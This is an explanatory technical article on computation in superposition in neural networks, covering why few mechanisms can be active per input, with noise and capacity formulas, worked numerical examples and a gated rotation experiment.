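# Why networks that compute in superposition should use few mechanisms per input, even when their features are dense

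## Features, mechanisms and two kinds of sparsity

In superposition, a neural network represents more pieces of information than it has dimensions. In computation in superposition, it also performs more separate computations than it has neurons. Both ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Storage works well as long as few of the stored items are present at once. For computation, the known theory mainly limits how many computations are used on the same input, rather than how much information is present.

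### Features and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into a list of numbers, and each layer then turns the previous list into a new one. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights are the numbers that determine how each list is computed from the one before. They are set during training and then stay the same for all inputs. A simple layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and passes each result through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU output is the activation of one neuron, and a neuron whose output is zero has no effect on later layers.

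A feature is a variable that the network represents, for instance whether a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in the space of activations. If feature i has the value f_i and the direction w_i, the activation vector is the sum f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … over all features. A later layer can read feature i back by taking the dot product of this vector with w_i. For directions of length one, the result is

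f_i + (w_i · w_1) f_1 + (w_i · w_2) f_2 + … (over all features other than i).

When all the directions are at right angles, every term after the first vanishes. But a space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles. Any further features must overlap with others, and the extra terms, called interference, then mix into the reading.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of superposition with two requirements. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The survey's smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the difference h = f_1 − f_2. ReLU(h) then returns the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both features are on, because h and both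 outputs are then zero. With p at 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would be wrong on one input in 100. However, when the network that stores the difference fails, it gets both features wrong. Its average number of wrong features per input is therefore 2p², compared with p for the other network, so it has no advantage once p reaches 1/2.

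Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU on the output. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the training error weighted some features more than others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and later in other geometric patterns. Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

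So dense features, which are non-zero on a large share of inputs, are poor candidates for superposition with one another. But they occur in trained networks, and they matter. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes a 24-dimensional part of the activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, that sparse dictionaries represent badly. Removing it multiplied the model's next-token prediction error (cross-entropy) by 7.5.

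### From storing to computing

The 2022 networks mostly stored features and read them back. A useful network also has to combine features into new ones and put the results where the next layer can use them. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) use the term "computation in superposition" only for networks that hold features in superposition and, across several layers, perform more computations on them than they have neurons.

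Computing in superposition is much harder than storage. In their construction, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of small computations it can do grows only with the square of the width, and falls as more of them run at once. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for yes-or-no features. The dimensions needed for storage grow with the logarithm of the number of features, but a network of width m that must be able to compute any task in a certain family can have at most roughly m²/log m outputs.

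Part of the reason is that an absent feature has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the activations and causes no interference, whereas the weights that carry out a computation stay in the matrix even when the current input doesn't require that computation.

### Mechanisms as parts of the weights

That makes it natural to count computations by the weights that perform them. A mechanism is a part of the network's weights that carries out one computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat the network's weights as one long list of numbers and each mechanism as another list of the same length, so that the lists for all the mechanisms add up to the original. For example, a network may have stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may lie across many neurons and several layers, yet they form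 a single vector in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, but one could delete the vector without affecting the output on other inputs.

A small example shows how a piece of the weights can go unused. The matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a ReLU after each, and is the sum of two pieces. Piece A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it adds the two inputs and sends the sum to the first neuron. Piece B has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), so it sends the difference to the second neuron. Both pieces are rank-one matrices, so each responds to one direction of the input and writes along one direction of the output.

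| Input | From piece A | From piece B | Output after ReLU | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | A |
| (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (0, −2) | (4, 0) | A |
| (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | A and B |

On the first input, B does nothing because the input has no component along the direction B responds to. On the second, B produces −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) points out these two ways for weights to go unused. In both cases the two input numbers are well away from zero, so part of the weights can go unused even when every input it reads is active.

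The same matrix can also be split into its columns. One piece then has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the other has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). These also add up exactly to W, but on the input (3, 3) the network now needs both pieces, because the second neuron stays at zero only because a 3 from one piece cancels a −3 from the other. On the input (3, 0), the column split needs one piece and the row split needs two. The number of active mechanisms therefore depends on how the weights are split, and the best split depends on which inputs the network usually receives.

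*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for splitting a network's weights into pieces, called parameter components. The components must sum to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. In practice, the 2026 paper by Braun and colleagues works with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and assembles components from those. It allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, which the method needs in order to find more mechanisms than neurons.

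A mechanism is active on an input if the network needs it to produce its output there, which one can test by deleting the mechanism and checking whether the output changes. Having few active mechanisms per input is different from the three kinds of sparsity that Leo Gao distinguishes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, in which features are rarely on, most features have no connection to one another, or most weights are zero. For example, the matrix W has no zero weights, but only one of its two pieces is needed on (3, 3).

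### Counting per input

Feature sparsity means that few features are non-zero on any one input, and mechanism sparsity means that few mechanisms are active on it. Both are counts per input, which are easy to confuse with how rarely each individual feature or mechanism occurs.

Suppose a network has 100,000 mechanisms and each is active on 1% of inputs. Although each one is rarely active, an average of 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 are active at once, which may be far too many for a layer with a few thousand neurons. Bringing the average down to 100 would require each mechanism to be active on only 0.1% of inputs. Doubling the number of mechanisms without making each one rarer would double the average.

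The average number of active mechanisms can also hide large variation between inputs. If the mechanisms switch on independently, the count is almost always between 900 and 1,100. If they all switch on together, on the same 1% of inputs, the average is still 1,000, but the count is 100,000 on those inputs and zero on the rest. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume a ceiling on the number of active mechanisms on each forward pass (one run of the network on one input), and the second network exceeds any useful ceiling.

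Features can also be dense without many of them being active on each input. If twenty features are each on half the time, all of them are dense, but only about ten are on for a typical input. A network can easily give each of the twenty its own direction, but it can't easily do the same for thousands of equally dense features.

Neither count gives the number of neurons that fire. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that about 20% of the neurons in the ReLU-like layers of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, are active at a time, far more than in their own construction. They do not take this as evidence against computation in superposition, because a network could also cancel noise with several neurons that are all active.

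Features and mechanisms can each be sparse or dense in the per-input sense, which gives four combinations:

| | Few mechanisms active | Many mechanisms active |
|---|---|---|
| **Few features non-zero** | The name of a minor novelist appears, and one mechanism supplies the title of a book. | The text is a chess game. That single feature is on, and hundreds of mechanisms each use it for a different calculation. |
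| **Many features non-zero** | Size, colour, shape and dozens of other attributes all have values, and one mechanism responds to the combination that means "giraffe". | A controller reads forty sensors that never rest, and needs all of its forty calculations at every moment. |

The controller can work perfectly well, but it needs enough neurons for all forty calculations, because they never free up neurons for one another. The chess case has the same problem, although it looks sparse by feature count. The giraffe case looks dense by that count, but almost all of the network's other mechanisms may be idle.

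### The thesis

The claim to test is that if a network performs more computations than it has neurons, over several layers, then only a small share of its mechanisms can be active on any one input. There is no such direct limit on the number of non-zero features, although storage still limits it. Shi and colleagues give a simple example of a storage limit, with three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. Each can be read perfectly when it is the only non-zero feature, but when all three have the same non-zero value, their directions cancel to zero and no decoder can tell the result from an empty input.

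Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put forward the general version of the argument in 2024. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected its error calculation in 2025. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and their co-authors built methods on the same idea, though they also have a separate reason to expect few active mechanisms. In their 2026 paper, Braun and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, since a network that did would have no separable parts to find. The capacity argument at least derives the sparsity from other premises. Assuming it is reasonable for a method, but the assumption isn't evidence about trained networks.

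*Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components*, a short online post, disputes this conclusion. It objects that a model might combine hundreds of features on a single input, in which case a search for the fewest parts produces a short description that misses what the model does. The post compares the model to an operating system, which may run thousands of parts to finish one task but which people still understand because the total number of parts is manageable. A reply to the post argues that all known methods for fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons rely on few of those computations being in use at a time.

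This reply covers only known methods, so it might not apply to a better construction. It also counts a computation as in use whenever its input departs from a resting value, even if the network doesn't need the computation. For example, on the input (1, 3), piece B of the small matrix receives −2 instead of zero, so it counts as in use, but the output would be the same without it.

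## Why weights limit how many mechanisms can work at once

Linsefors and Bushnaq derived the limit on active mechanisms by designing a network that computes in superposition and working out where its errors come from. They packed many small networks into one large network that has too few neurons to keep them separate. Most of the noise travels through the small networks that are not in use.

### Packing small networks into a large one

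The construction has T small networks, which serve as the mechanisms. Each has several layers of d neurons. In every layer, mechanism t multiplies its d activations by its own d × d weight matrix, w_t, and applies a ReLU. The large network has the same number of layers, with D neurons in each. Since D is smaller than Td, the mechanisms must share neurons. At most z mechanisms are active on any input.

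Linsefors and Bushnaq assign a group of S neurons in the large network to every small neuron. A matrix E_t copies the activations of mechanism t onto its groups, and a matrix U_t reads each activation back by averaging over its group. The weight matrix for one layer of the large network is then the sum

W = E_1 w_1 U_1 + E_2 w_2 U_2 + … + E_T w_T U_T.

Read from right to left, each term collects one mechanism's activations from the previous layer, multiplies them by that mechanism's weights, and writes the result to the mechanism's groups in the next layer. The terms add up to the full matrix, as pieces A and B do in the two-by-two example.

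The groups have to overlap, but Linsefors and Bushnaq choose them so that any two share at most one neuron. They also reshuffle the groups at every layer, so that two mechanisms that collide in one layer usually don't collide in the next. If one mechanism carries a signal of size 1, another mechanism reading its own groups picks up 1/S of that signal when the two collide, and nothing otherwise. The probability of a collision is about dS²/D, so the mean square of the stray signal is (dS²/D) × (1/S²) = d/D. The group size cancels out because larger groups collide more often but each collision adds less stray signal.

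The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. At most z mechanisms are active on any input, and z is much smaller than D/d.
2. An inactive mechanism tolerates a little noise: a small error in its activations in one layer does not change its activations in the next.
3. All activations of an inactive mechanism are zero.
4. The weights of different mechanisms in the same layer are uncorrelated.

The first assumption is the usual sparsity condition for superposition. The second is essential, but a mechanism that lacks it can gain it through two extra neurons that help keep the mechanism off. Linsefors and Bushnaq think something similar would work without the third and fourth, though the construction would be more complicated. A follow-up post from December 2025, *rotations in superposition*, adds a fifth assumption, that an active mechanism must not amplify noise relative to its signal. The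 original calculation already needed this, because otherwise even a tiny error would overwhelm the signal in a deep enough mechanism.

### Why idle mechanisms still cause noise

An inactive mechanism has zero activations, but its term is still part of W. Because of the overlaps, U_u reads fragments of the active mechanisms' signals instead of zero when mechanism u is inactive. The weights w_u transform these fragments as if they were real inputs, and the result reaches neurons in the next layer, including some that an active mechanism is using.

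A network with D = 1,000 neurons per layer and T = 500 mechanisms of width d = 4 would need 2,000 neurons per layer to keep the mechanisms separate, twice as many as it has. With groups of S = 6 neurons, each neuron belongs to 12 groups, and two mechanisms collide with a probability of 14.4%.

Suppose that only one mechanism is active and that the weights neither enlarge nor shrink what they multiply. About 72 of the 499 idle mechanisms collide with the active one, and each reads a sixth of its signal. In the next layer, about ten of those 72 collide with the active mechanism again, and it reads a sixth of what each of them wrote. It therefore receives about ten stray contributions, each 1/36 the size of the original signal. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, leaving noise of about √10/36, or 9% of the signal, even though every other mechanism is idle.

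### How the errors add up

The general calculation follows the same two steps. First, each of the z active mechanisms leaks a signal with mean square d/D into every other mechanism. For an idle mechanism these leaks add up to a typical error of

√(zd/D),

which Linsefors and Bushnaq call the embedding overlap error. An active mechanism has one fewer neighbour to disturb it, so z − 1 replaces z.

Second, the T mechanisms, nearly all of them idle, pass their errors on. Each contributes its own mean square error, zd/D, reduced by another factor of d/D for the chance and size of a collision. The sum is T × (d/D) × (zd/D), so an active mechanism receives a typical error of

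√(zTd²/D²).

This is the propagation error, the largest error in the construction. It appears only from the second layer on, because the first layer has no earlier errors to pass along. The designer can also choose how to place the inputs, and can do each mechanism's first multiplication before packing the mechanisms together. A toy model with a single computing layer therefore has no propagation error. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of such a model to imitate later layers.

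A third error arises when noise pushes a ReLU across its threshold. It does not matter, because it is never larger than the noise that caused it, and the estimates of the other two errors already allow for it.

In the example, Td²/D² is 0.008, which gives the following values relative to a signal of 1:

| Active mechanisms (z) | Overlap error in an idle mechanism | Propagation error in an active mechanism, layer 2 | The same, layer 6 |
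|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 2.0 |

The noise is almost as large as the signal by the second layer with 100 active mechanisms, but not until the sixth with 25. The true errors would be somewhat larger, because the last two columns leave out the overlap error between active mechanisms, which isn't negligible when the mechanisms need only twice the available neurons. The last row is also outside the theory's range, since 100 is not much smaller than D/d = 250.

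The last column is larger because active mechanisms pick up new noise in every layer. The noise from different layers is roughly independent, so the mean squares add, and the typical error in layer l is √((l − 1)zTd²/D²). Idle mechanisms do not accumulate noise in this way because their neurons sit on the flat part of the ReLU, where a small error still produces an output of zero. The error goes no further unless it reaches a neuron that an active mechanism has turned on.

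Without this clearing, every idle mechanism would pass its errors to every other mechanism it collides with, and the noise would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer. In the example, where the mechanisms need twice the available neurons, that factor is √2, or about 1.4, so noise starting at 0.06 would match the signal by the eighth or ninth layer. With the clearing and a single active mechanism, by the formula, this would take about 125 layers. If the mechanisms needed ten times the available neurons, uncleared noise would more than triple in every layer.

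Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each mechanism will use only a small fraction of the network's neurons, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In the example, each mechanism uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons. They have not investigated whether other operations in real networks, such as layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations), could also remove noise.

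### From noise to capacity

The squared propagation error, zTd²/D², is z times the ratio of the mechanisms' total weights per layer, Td², to the large network's, D². In the example, the mechanisms have 8,000 weights per layer and the network has 1,000,000, a ratio of 0.8%. Even with a ratio this small, 25 active mechanisms give a squared error of 0.2, which makes the noise almost half as large as the signal.

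The same quantity can be written as (z/T) × (Td/D)². The first factor is the share of mechanisms that are active, and the second is the square of the ratio of the mechanisms' combined width to the network's width. The more a network computes in superposition, the smaller the share of its mechanisms that can work on any one input. If the mechanisms' combined width is twice the network's, the active share has to be well below 1/4. If it is ten times the network's, the share has to be well below 1%, and at a hundred times, well below 0.01%.

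That condition keeps the typical error small, but a few inputs might still go badly wrong. To estimate the worst case, Linsefors and Bushnaq count the possible combinations of z active mechanisms. Each combination gives z values of the noise, one for each active mechanism. The largest of n random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean, and here ln n is roughly z ln T. The worst error is therefore about

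√(z²T log(T) d²/D²).

In the example, the method gives a worst second-layer error of about 0.3 with one active mechanism, 0.9 with three and 1.5 with five. With five, the typical noise is only a fifth of the signal, but there are about 255 billion ways to choose five mechanisms from 500, and for some of them the noise would exceed the signal of at least one mechanism. The estimate treats the draws as independent. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge that this can't be quite right, because the groups stay the same from one input to the next.

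The worst case is also why each small neuron gets a group of several neurons. If a mechanism overlaps with all z active ones, its overlap error is about z/S, where S is the group size. With groups of six, six active mechanisms could produce a false signal as large as a real one. Larger groups would reduce this error, but they make it harder to ensure that no two groups share more than one neuron.

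For every mechanism to work on every permitted input, the worst error has to be small. This gives the central formula:

T_max = Õ(D²/(z²d²)).

The symbol Õ means "up to constant and logarithmic factors". The number of active mechanisms is squared because extra ones both add noise and increase the number of combinations that might go wrong.

In the example, D²/d² is 62,500. Dividing by z² gives a capacity of 2,500 mechanisms when five are active and only 100 when 25 are. If each mechanism had its own neurons, the layer could hold 250, so by this formula sharing neurons reduces capacity once more than about 16 mechanisms are active. More generally, sharing increases capacity only when z is below √(D/d), ignoring the factors hidden in Õ. If the network can tolerate failures on rare inputs, the condition on typical errors gives a higher capacity of D²/(zd²), which exceeds D/d for any z below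 D/d.

This pressure disappears when Td ≤ D, because each mechanism can have its own neurons and W can keep them separate. All of the mechanisms can then run on every input without interfering with one another, like the controller's forty calculations.

### Storing is much cheaper than computing

Linsefors and Bushnaq compare their result with a storage formula from an earlier post, *some costs of superposition*. The post derives this formula from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. With m features and n neurons, the overlap between any two directions can be as low as about √(8 ln(m)/n). If l features are on, their interference adds up to about √(8l ln(m)/n). To keep the interference below 1, m can be as large as e^(n/(8l)).

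The T mechanisms have Td variables between them, of which up to zd are in use at once. Substituting these numbers gives a storage capacity of about

(1/d) × e^(D/(8zd)).

For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, that is about nine trillion mechanisms' worth of variables, compared with 62,500 for computation. With z = 5, however, the formula gives only 130, although 250 sets of four variables fit into the layer at right angles without interfering, so its constants can't be trusted. Commenters on the post found the same problem. One applied the formula to 100 features in 100 dimensions, where it allows fewer than three to be on at once, although all 100 could be. Another noted that random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√n. The post's author agreed that the lemma describes the worst pair of features rather than a typical pair.

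Growth rates are a sounder way to compare the two capacities. With five active mechanisms, making the layer ten times as wide raises the computing formula's value from 2,500 to 250,000 and the storage formula's from 130 to more than 10²⁶.

The difference is that each additional mechanism adds permanent weights through which noise can travel, so the total number of mechanisms matters directly in computation. In storage, only the features that are on cause interference, and the total number of features matters only through its logarithm, because a larger set of directions must include some that overlap more.

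Storage in superposition also reduces precision. According to *some costs of superposition*, the number of distinguishable levels for each feature is about √(n/(8l ln m)). A layer with n = 10,000 neurons and m = 100,000 features, l = 20 of them on at once, could distinguish only about two levels per feature, little more than on and off. The post left open whether the noise would compound over many layers. In the one design covered by the later calculation, it does compound, but slowly, if the idle mechanisms remove their share of it.

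### Mechanisms cannot outnumber parameters

The first version of the argument, Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), concluded that T mechanisms with n parameters each fit into a network with about zTn parameters if z of the mechanisms are active at once. The number of mechanisms was therefore proportional to the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. Each mechanism was a small network with a residual stream, a shared list of activations to which each layer adds its results.

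The noise calculation was correct for a single layer but not for several. The proof assumed that the accumulated error stayed small from one layer to the next, but Linsefors found that it grows too quickly. In that design, every mechanism, idle or not, reads its result from the shared neurons and writes it back into the residual stream, so errors from idle mechanisms return in every layer. The 2025 design limits and reshuffles the overlaps, and relies on the flat part of the ReLU to stop the noise.

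According to a correction note from August 2025, the mistakes do not change the main conclusions very much. For typical errors, with n = d² and D² parameters per layer, the old and new capacity formulas both give about D²/(zd²) mechanisms. The stricter z² comes from the worst-case estimate.

A network can't perform more distinct operations than it has parameters, even though it can have more features than activation dimensions. This limit doesn't depend on how the noise behaves, because specifying each operation takes some minimum number of bits, and the weights have to contain the bits for all of the operations together.

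*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit of this kind for logical tasks. Its main example is a network that computes an ordered list of ANDs, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both true. An architecture that can compute any such list needs different weights for each one. With 1,000 inputs, 499,500 pairs are possible, so specifying a list of 10,000 different pairs takes about 189,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, that requires almost 24,000 weights, or a single square layer about 154 neurons wide. In general, the number of bits has to grow at least as fast as m′ log m′, where m′ is the number of outputs.

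The proof makes no assumptions about the network's structure or activation function, so the roughly quadratic relation between neurons and computations is not specific to one design. The same rate of growth holds even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a chosen set of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the limit applies to an architecture that must handle every list, and that a particular function may need much less. For example, computing the AND of every possible pair follows one regular pattern, and known constructions do it with fewer neurons than the general limit would suggest.

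However, the proof limits the total number of computations, not the number active at once. It holds even when only two inputs are on at a time. The evidence that more activity requires a larger network comes mostly from particular constructions. Adler and Shavit designed a network that computes any list of ANDs without errors when at most two inputs are on, using close to the minimum number of neurons. To handle v active inputs, it has to grow by a factor of about v × 2^v × log m, where m is the number of inputs. At v = 10, the first two factors multiply to 10,240. In another construction, which Shi and colleagues review, a network imitates a logical circuit with n gates per layer, of which at most k are on. The required width is proportional to n^(2/3) × k², so doubling k quadruples the width. The source gives only a sketch of the proof.

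Some sparsity is unavoidable if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is true. The conjecture is that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes about as long as checking every pair. Adler and Shavit note that it would be refuted if a single layer could compute ANDs even slightly in superposition with no limit on the number of active inputs. But such tasks can't separate the effects of feature sparsity and mechanism sparsity, because the two rise and fall together. Ten active inputs, for example, make up to 45 ANDs true and partly drive many others.

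### Testing the error formulas

*Rotations in superposition* tests the theory on a network with weights set by hand. The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 mechanisms of width four, the most that the method for assigning groups of six could fit. Each mechanism rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in every layer if its on/off variable is on. Error is scaled so that always guessing the average answer gives an error of 1.

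The average mechanism beat that baseline for the first four of five rotations when one mechanism was active, and for the first three when two or three were active. The worst cases failed much sooner. With one mechanism active, all 557 still beat the baseline after two rotations. With two active, all of them beat it only after the first rotation, and with three, at least one mechanism failed on some input at the first rotation.

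The measured errors closely matched the formulas while they were small, but then grew faster than predicted. The theory assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that serves only idle mechanisms. When noise does switch one on, the neuron lets through more noise, which can switch on other such neurons. The post calls this runaway process a "seizure" and concludes that about 2D/d mechanisms, the same twofold crowding as in the example above, were already hard to fit. Extra layers that only clean up errors might help, but they can restore only variables with a fixed set of allowed values, such as the on/off variables, not the rotated vectors.

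Part of the difficulty comes from constant factors that the capacity formula leaves out. For these rotations, the post's more detailed formula predicts a mean square error in the second layer of about 0.008 with one active mechanism and about 0.14 with two, whereas the simple formula predicts that the error would only double. The increase is so large mainly because the mechanisms share the weights that handle the on/off variable, and these weights pass on a strong signal.

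In a reply below the post, its author says the theory works when T(d/D)² < 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 mechanisms, which is exactly the range in which each could have its own neurons. So the experiment supports the error formulas but does not demonstrate accurate computation far into superposition. If the threshold stays the same for wider networks, the theory would work further into superposition. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, it could cover mechanisms of width four that would need up to ten times as many neurons if they shared none.

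### What counts towards the limit

The limit applies to mechanisms and places almost no restriction on what happens inside them. In the rotation test, both coordinates of an active mechanism's vector are usually non-zero, and together they encode an angle. The formula doesn't depend on how dense these variables are, or on whether the information they carry lies along a single direction. Bushnaq and Mendel also concluded in 2024 that mechanisms need to activate sparsely, but that the representations inside them don't have to be sparse or linear. The formula does depend on the width d, so mechanisms that need many neurons use up the capacity faster.

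The formula also assumes that the mechanisms are independent, but facts that lead to the same answer may not be. *rotations in superposition* gives the example of a model that stores both the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Both answers are Paris, so the model does not need to keep the two results apart, and a single mechanism for texts that continue with "Paris" could serve both. A network may therefore store many more facts than it has independent mechanisms.

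One mechanism's output can also be another's input. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one detector responds to dogs facing left and another to dogs facing right, and both provide input to a third that responds to dogs facing either way. Bushnaq and Mendel would treat the third as a separate mechanism because it is used on a different set of inputs. But Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that their result may not apply directly to interacting mechanisms, since the connections between them also take up space in the weights.

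The assumption that idle mechanisms have zero activations is more restrictive. In the construction, every mechanism has its own inputs and is idle when all of them are zero. Suppose instead that 300 of the 500 mechanisms in the example share an input that is non-zero when the text is in French. If all 300 counted as active on a French text, the formula would predict a typical noise of about 1.5 times the signal. But most of them may lack the other inputs they need, in which case deleting them wouldn't change the output. The derivation doesn't cover this case. These mechanisms can count as idle only if something holds their neurons at zero while the French input is on.

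## How a mechanism stays off while its inputs are on

An idle mechanism may have to keep its neurons at zero despite a strong input, such as the one that 300 mechanisms share when the text is French. It also must not respond to the fragments of other mechanisms' signals that reach it through shared neurons. It can do both with a threshold and a gate, a variable that controls whether the mechanism responds to its inputs.

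### Why a purely linear mechanism passes on noise

Every idle mechanism picks up a little noise, and if hundreds of them pass it on, the combined noise soon overwhelms the signal. An idle mechanism therefore has to output zero for every sufficiently small input, not just for an input of exactly zero.

A linear mechanism, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, can't return zero for all small inputs and still respond to large ones. Its output grows in proportion to its input, and every large input is a multiple of a small one, so if it returned zero for all small inputs, it would return zero for all large ones too.

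The hand-coded test in *rotations in superposition* had this problem at first, because its mechanisms were plain rotations of two-dimensional vectors. A rotation preserves length, so noise of size 0.1 comes out as noise of size 0.1, pointing in another direction. Every non-constant analytic function (one that equals a power series around each point) has the same problem. An analytic function that is constant on a small region is constant everywhere, so a non-constant one can't output zero for all small inputs.

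A ReLU avoids the problem because it is flat on one side of its corner. But an idle neuron that sits exactly at the corner still lets positive noise through, so it needs a negative bias, a constant added to its input before the ReLU. For example, ReLU(x − 0.25) returns zero for any noise up to 0.25. Linsefors and Bushnaq use simplified layers without biases in their calculation, and acknowledge that their assumptions about idle mechanisms can't all hold without one. The rotation test adds the biases.

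In real models the flatness may be only approximate. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is analytic and so not exactly flat over any interval. Around an input of −3, it passes on about 1% of any small change.

### Protecting both "off" and "on"

One ReLU protects only the off state. A gate has two correct values, 0 and 1, and noise can disturb either of them. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest combining two neurons:

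ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

This function is 0 when x is below 0, rises with x until both reach 1, and stays at 1 after that. When x is above 1, both neurons are on, so noise in x changes both by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

The two flat parts begin exactly at 0 and 1, which leaves no room for noise on the inner side of either value. The rotation test uses a steeper version with a margin of 0.25 at each end:

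new gate = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

where α is the gate's value in the previous layer.

| Gate before (α) | First neuron | Second neuron | Gate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A single neuron, ReLU(2α − 1), would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any error in a gate that is on. An error of 0.01 would reach 0.32 after five layers.

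The best threshold depends on how many units should be off and how many should be on. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a simpler task. A vector stores many on/off features in random directions, and a separate output unit for each pair of features reports whether both are on. Without noise, each unit reads 0, 1 or 2. If 10 of 10,000 features are on, only 45 pairs have both features on, whereas 99,900 have exactly one. There are therefore far more units where noise could cause a false positive than a false negative.

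Raising the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 helps the mechanisms that should stay off, which outnumber those that should turn on. In the limit where the stored features vastly outnumber the active ones, the best threshold cuts the required vector width to a quarter of what it is at 1.5. The gain is smaller at more ordinary sizes. With 10 of 10,000 features on, Li and colleagues' formulas for getting every output right give a width of about 1,660 for a threshold of 1.5 and about 1,150 for the best threshold, which is near 1.6.

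The rotation test also has far more idle gates than active ones, so its symmetrical step may not be the best choice. But raising the lower threshold while keeping the margin at 1 requires a steeper step, and the larger weights this needs would cause more noise elsewhere.

### Adding a gate to a rotation

In the final version of the test, each mechanism rotates its vector only if its gate is 1. Let r be one coordinate of the rotated vector. The mechanism computes

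new coordinate = ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

and does the same for the other coordinate.

A vector of length at most 1 has every coordinate between −1 and 1, before and after rotation. If the gate is 1, the expression becomes ReLU(r + 1) − 1. No coordinate of r + 1 is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the result is r. If the gate is 0, the expression becomes ReLU(r − 1), which is zero because no coordinate of r − 1 is positive.

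For example, a rotation by 90 degrees turns (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6). With the gate on, the two neurons hold 0.2 and 1.6, and subtracting 1 from each gives the rotated vector. With the gate off, the neurons receive −1.8 and −0.4, and both stay at zero. The mechanism's input has the same strength in both cases, but when the gate is off, deleting the mechanism would not change the output.

An idle mechanism can have non-zero inputs, a case the original calculation excluded. Even if its input vector were non-zero on every input to the network, the mechanism would be active only when its gate was on.

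A strong input reduces how much noise a mechanism can tolerate while it is off. When the vector is zero and the gate is off, the total noise must exceed 1 to switch a neuron on. If the vector has length 1 and its rotated version lies along an axis, r can equal 1, and then any positive noise switches the neuron on. A larger negative bias would let the mechanism tolerate more noise, but turning the mechanism on would then require a stronger gate signal, and errors in the gate would have more effect.

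A non-zero input takes up space in the shared neurons even when its mechanism is off. While it is stored there, it leaks into other mechanisms just as an active mechanism's signal does. The gate that keeps the mechanism off only stops the input from going any further.

The formula implies that a gated mechanism can stay off when its inputs are at full strength, but the rotation test did not measure how well this works in a crowded network. Each idle mechanism in the test started with both its gate and its vector at zero, so the gates only had to block stray signals.

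The gate adds two neurons to a mechanism. For a rotation, this doubles the width d from two to four and cuts the capacity, D²/(z²d²), to a quarter. For a mechanism that already has 100 neurons, capacity falls by about 4%.

Something also has to set the gate. In the test, the input contains the gate's correct value, and each layer recomputes it from the previous layer's value. Copying the original values from layer to layer would have been safer, but the test was meant to represent networks where the gate depends on more complicated logic. *Rotations in superposition* predicts, in a reply below the post, that in a real network the choice of later mechanisms depends on what earlier layers compute.

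### How idle mechanisms switched on by mistake

The test packed 557 of these mechanisms into six layers of 1,000 neurons. The runaway noise there began in the gates of idle mechanisms.

Any two groups of six neurons share at most one neuron, so after the first layer, an active mechanism adds either 0 or 1/6 (about 0.17) to an idle gate's reading. A contribution from one active mechanism is below the gate's threshold of 0.25, but contributions from two add up to 0.33, which exceeds it.

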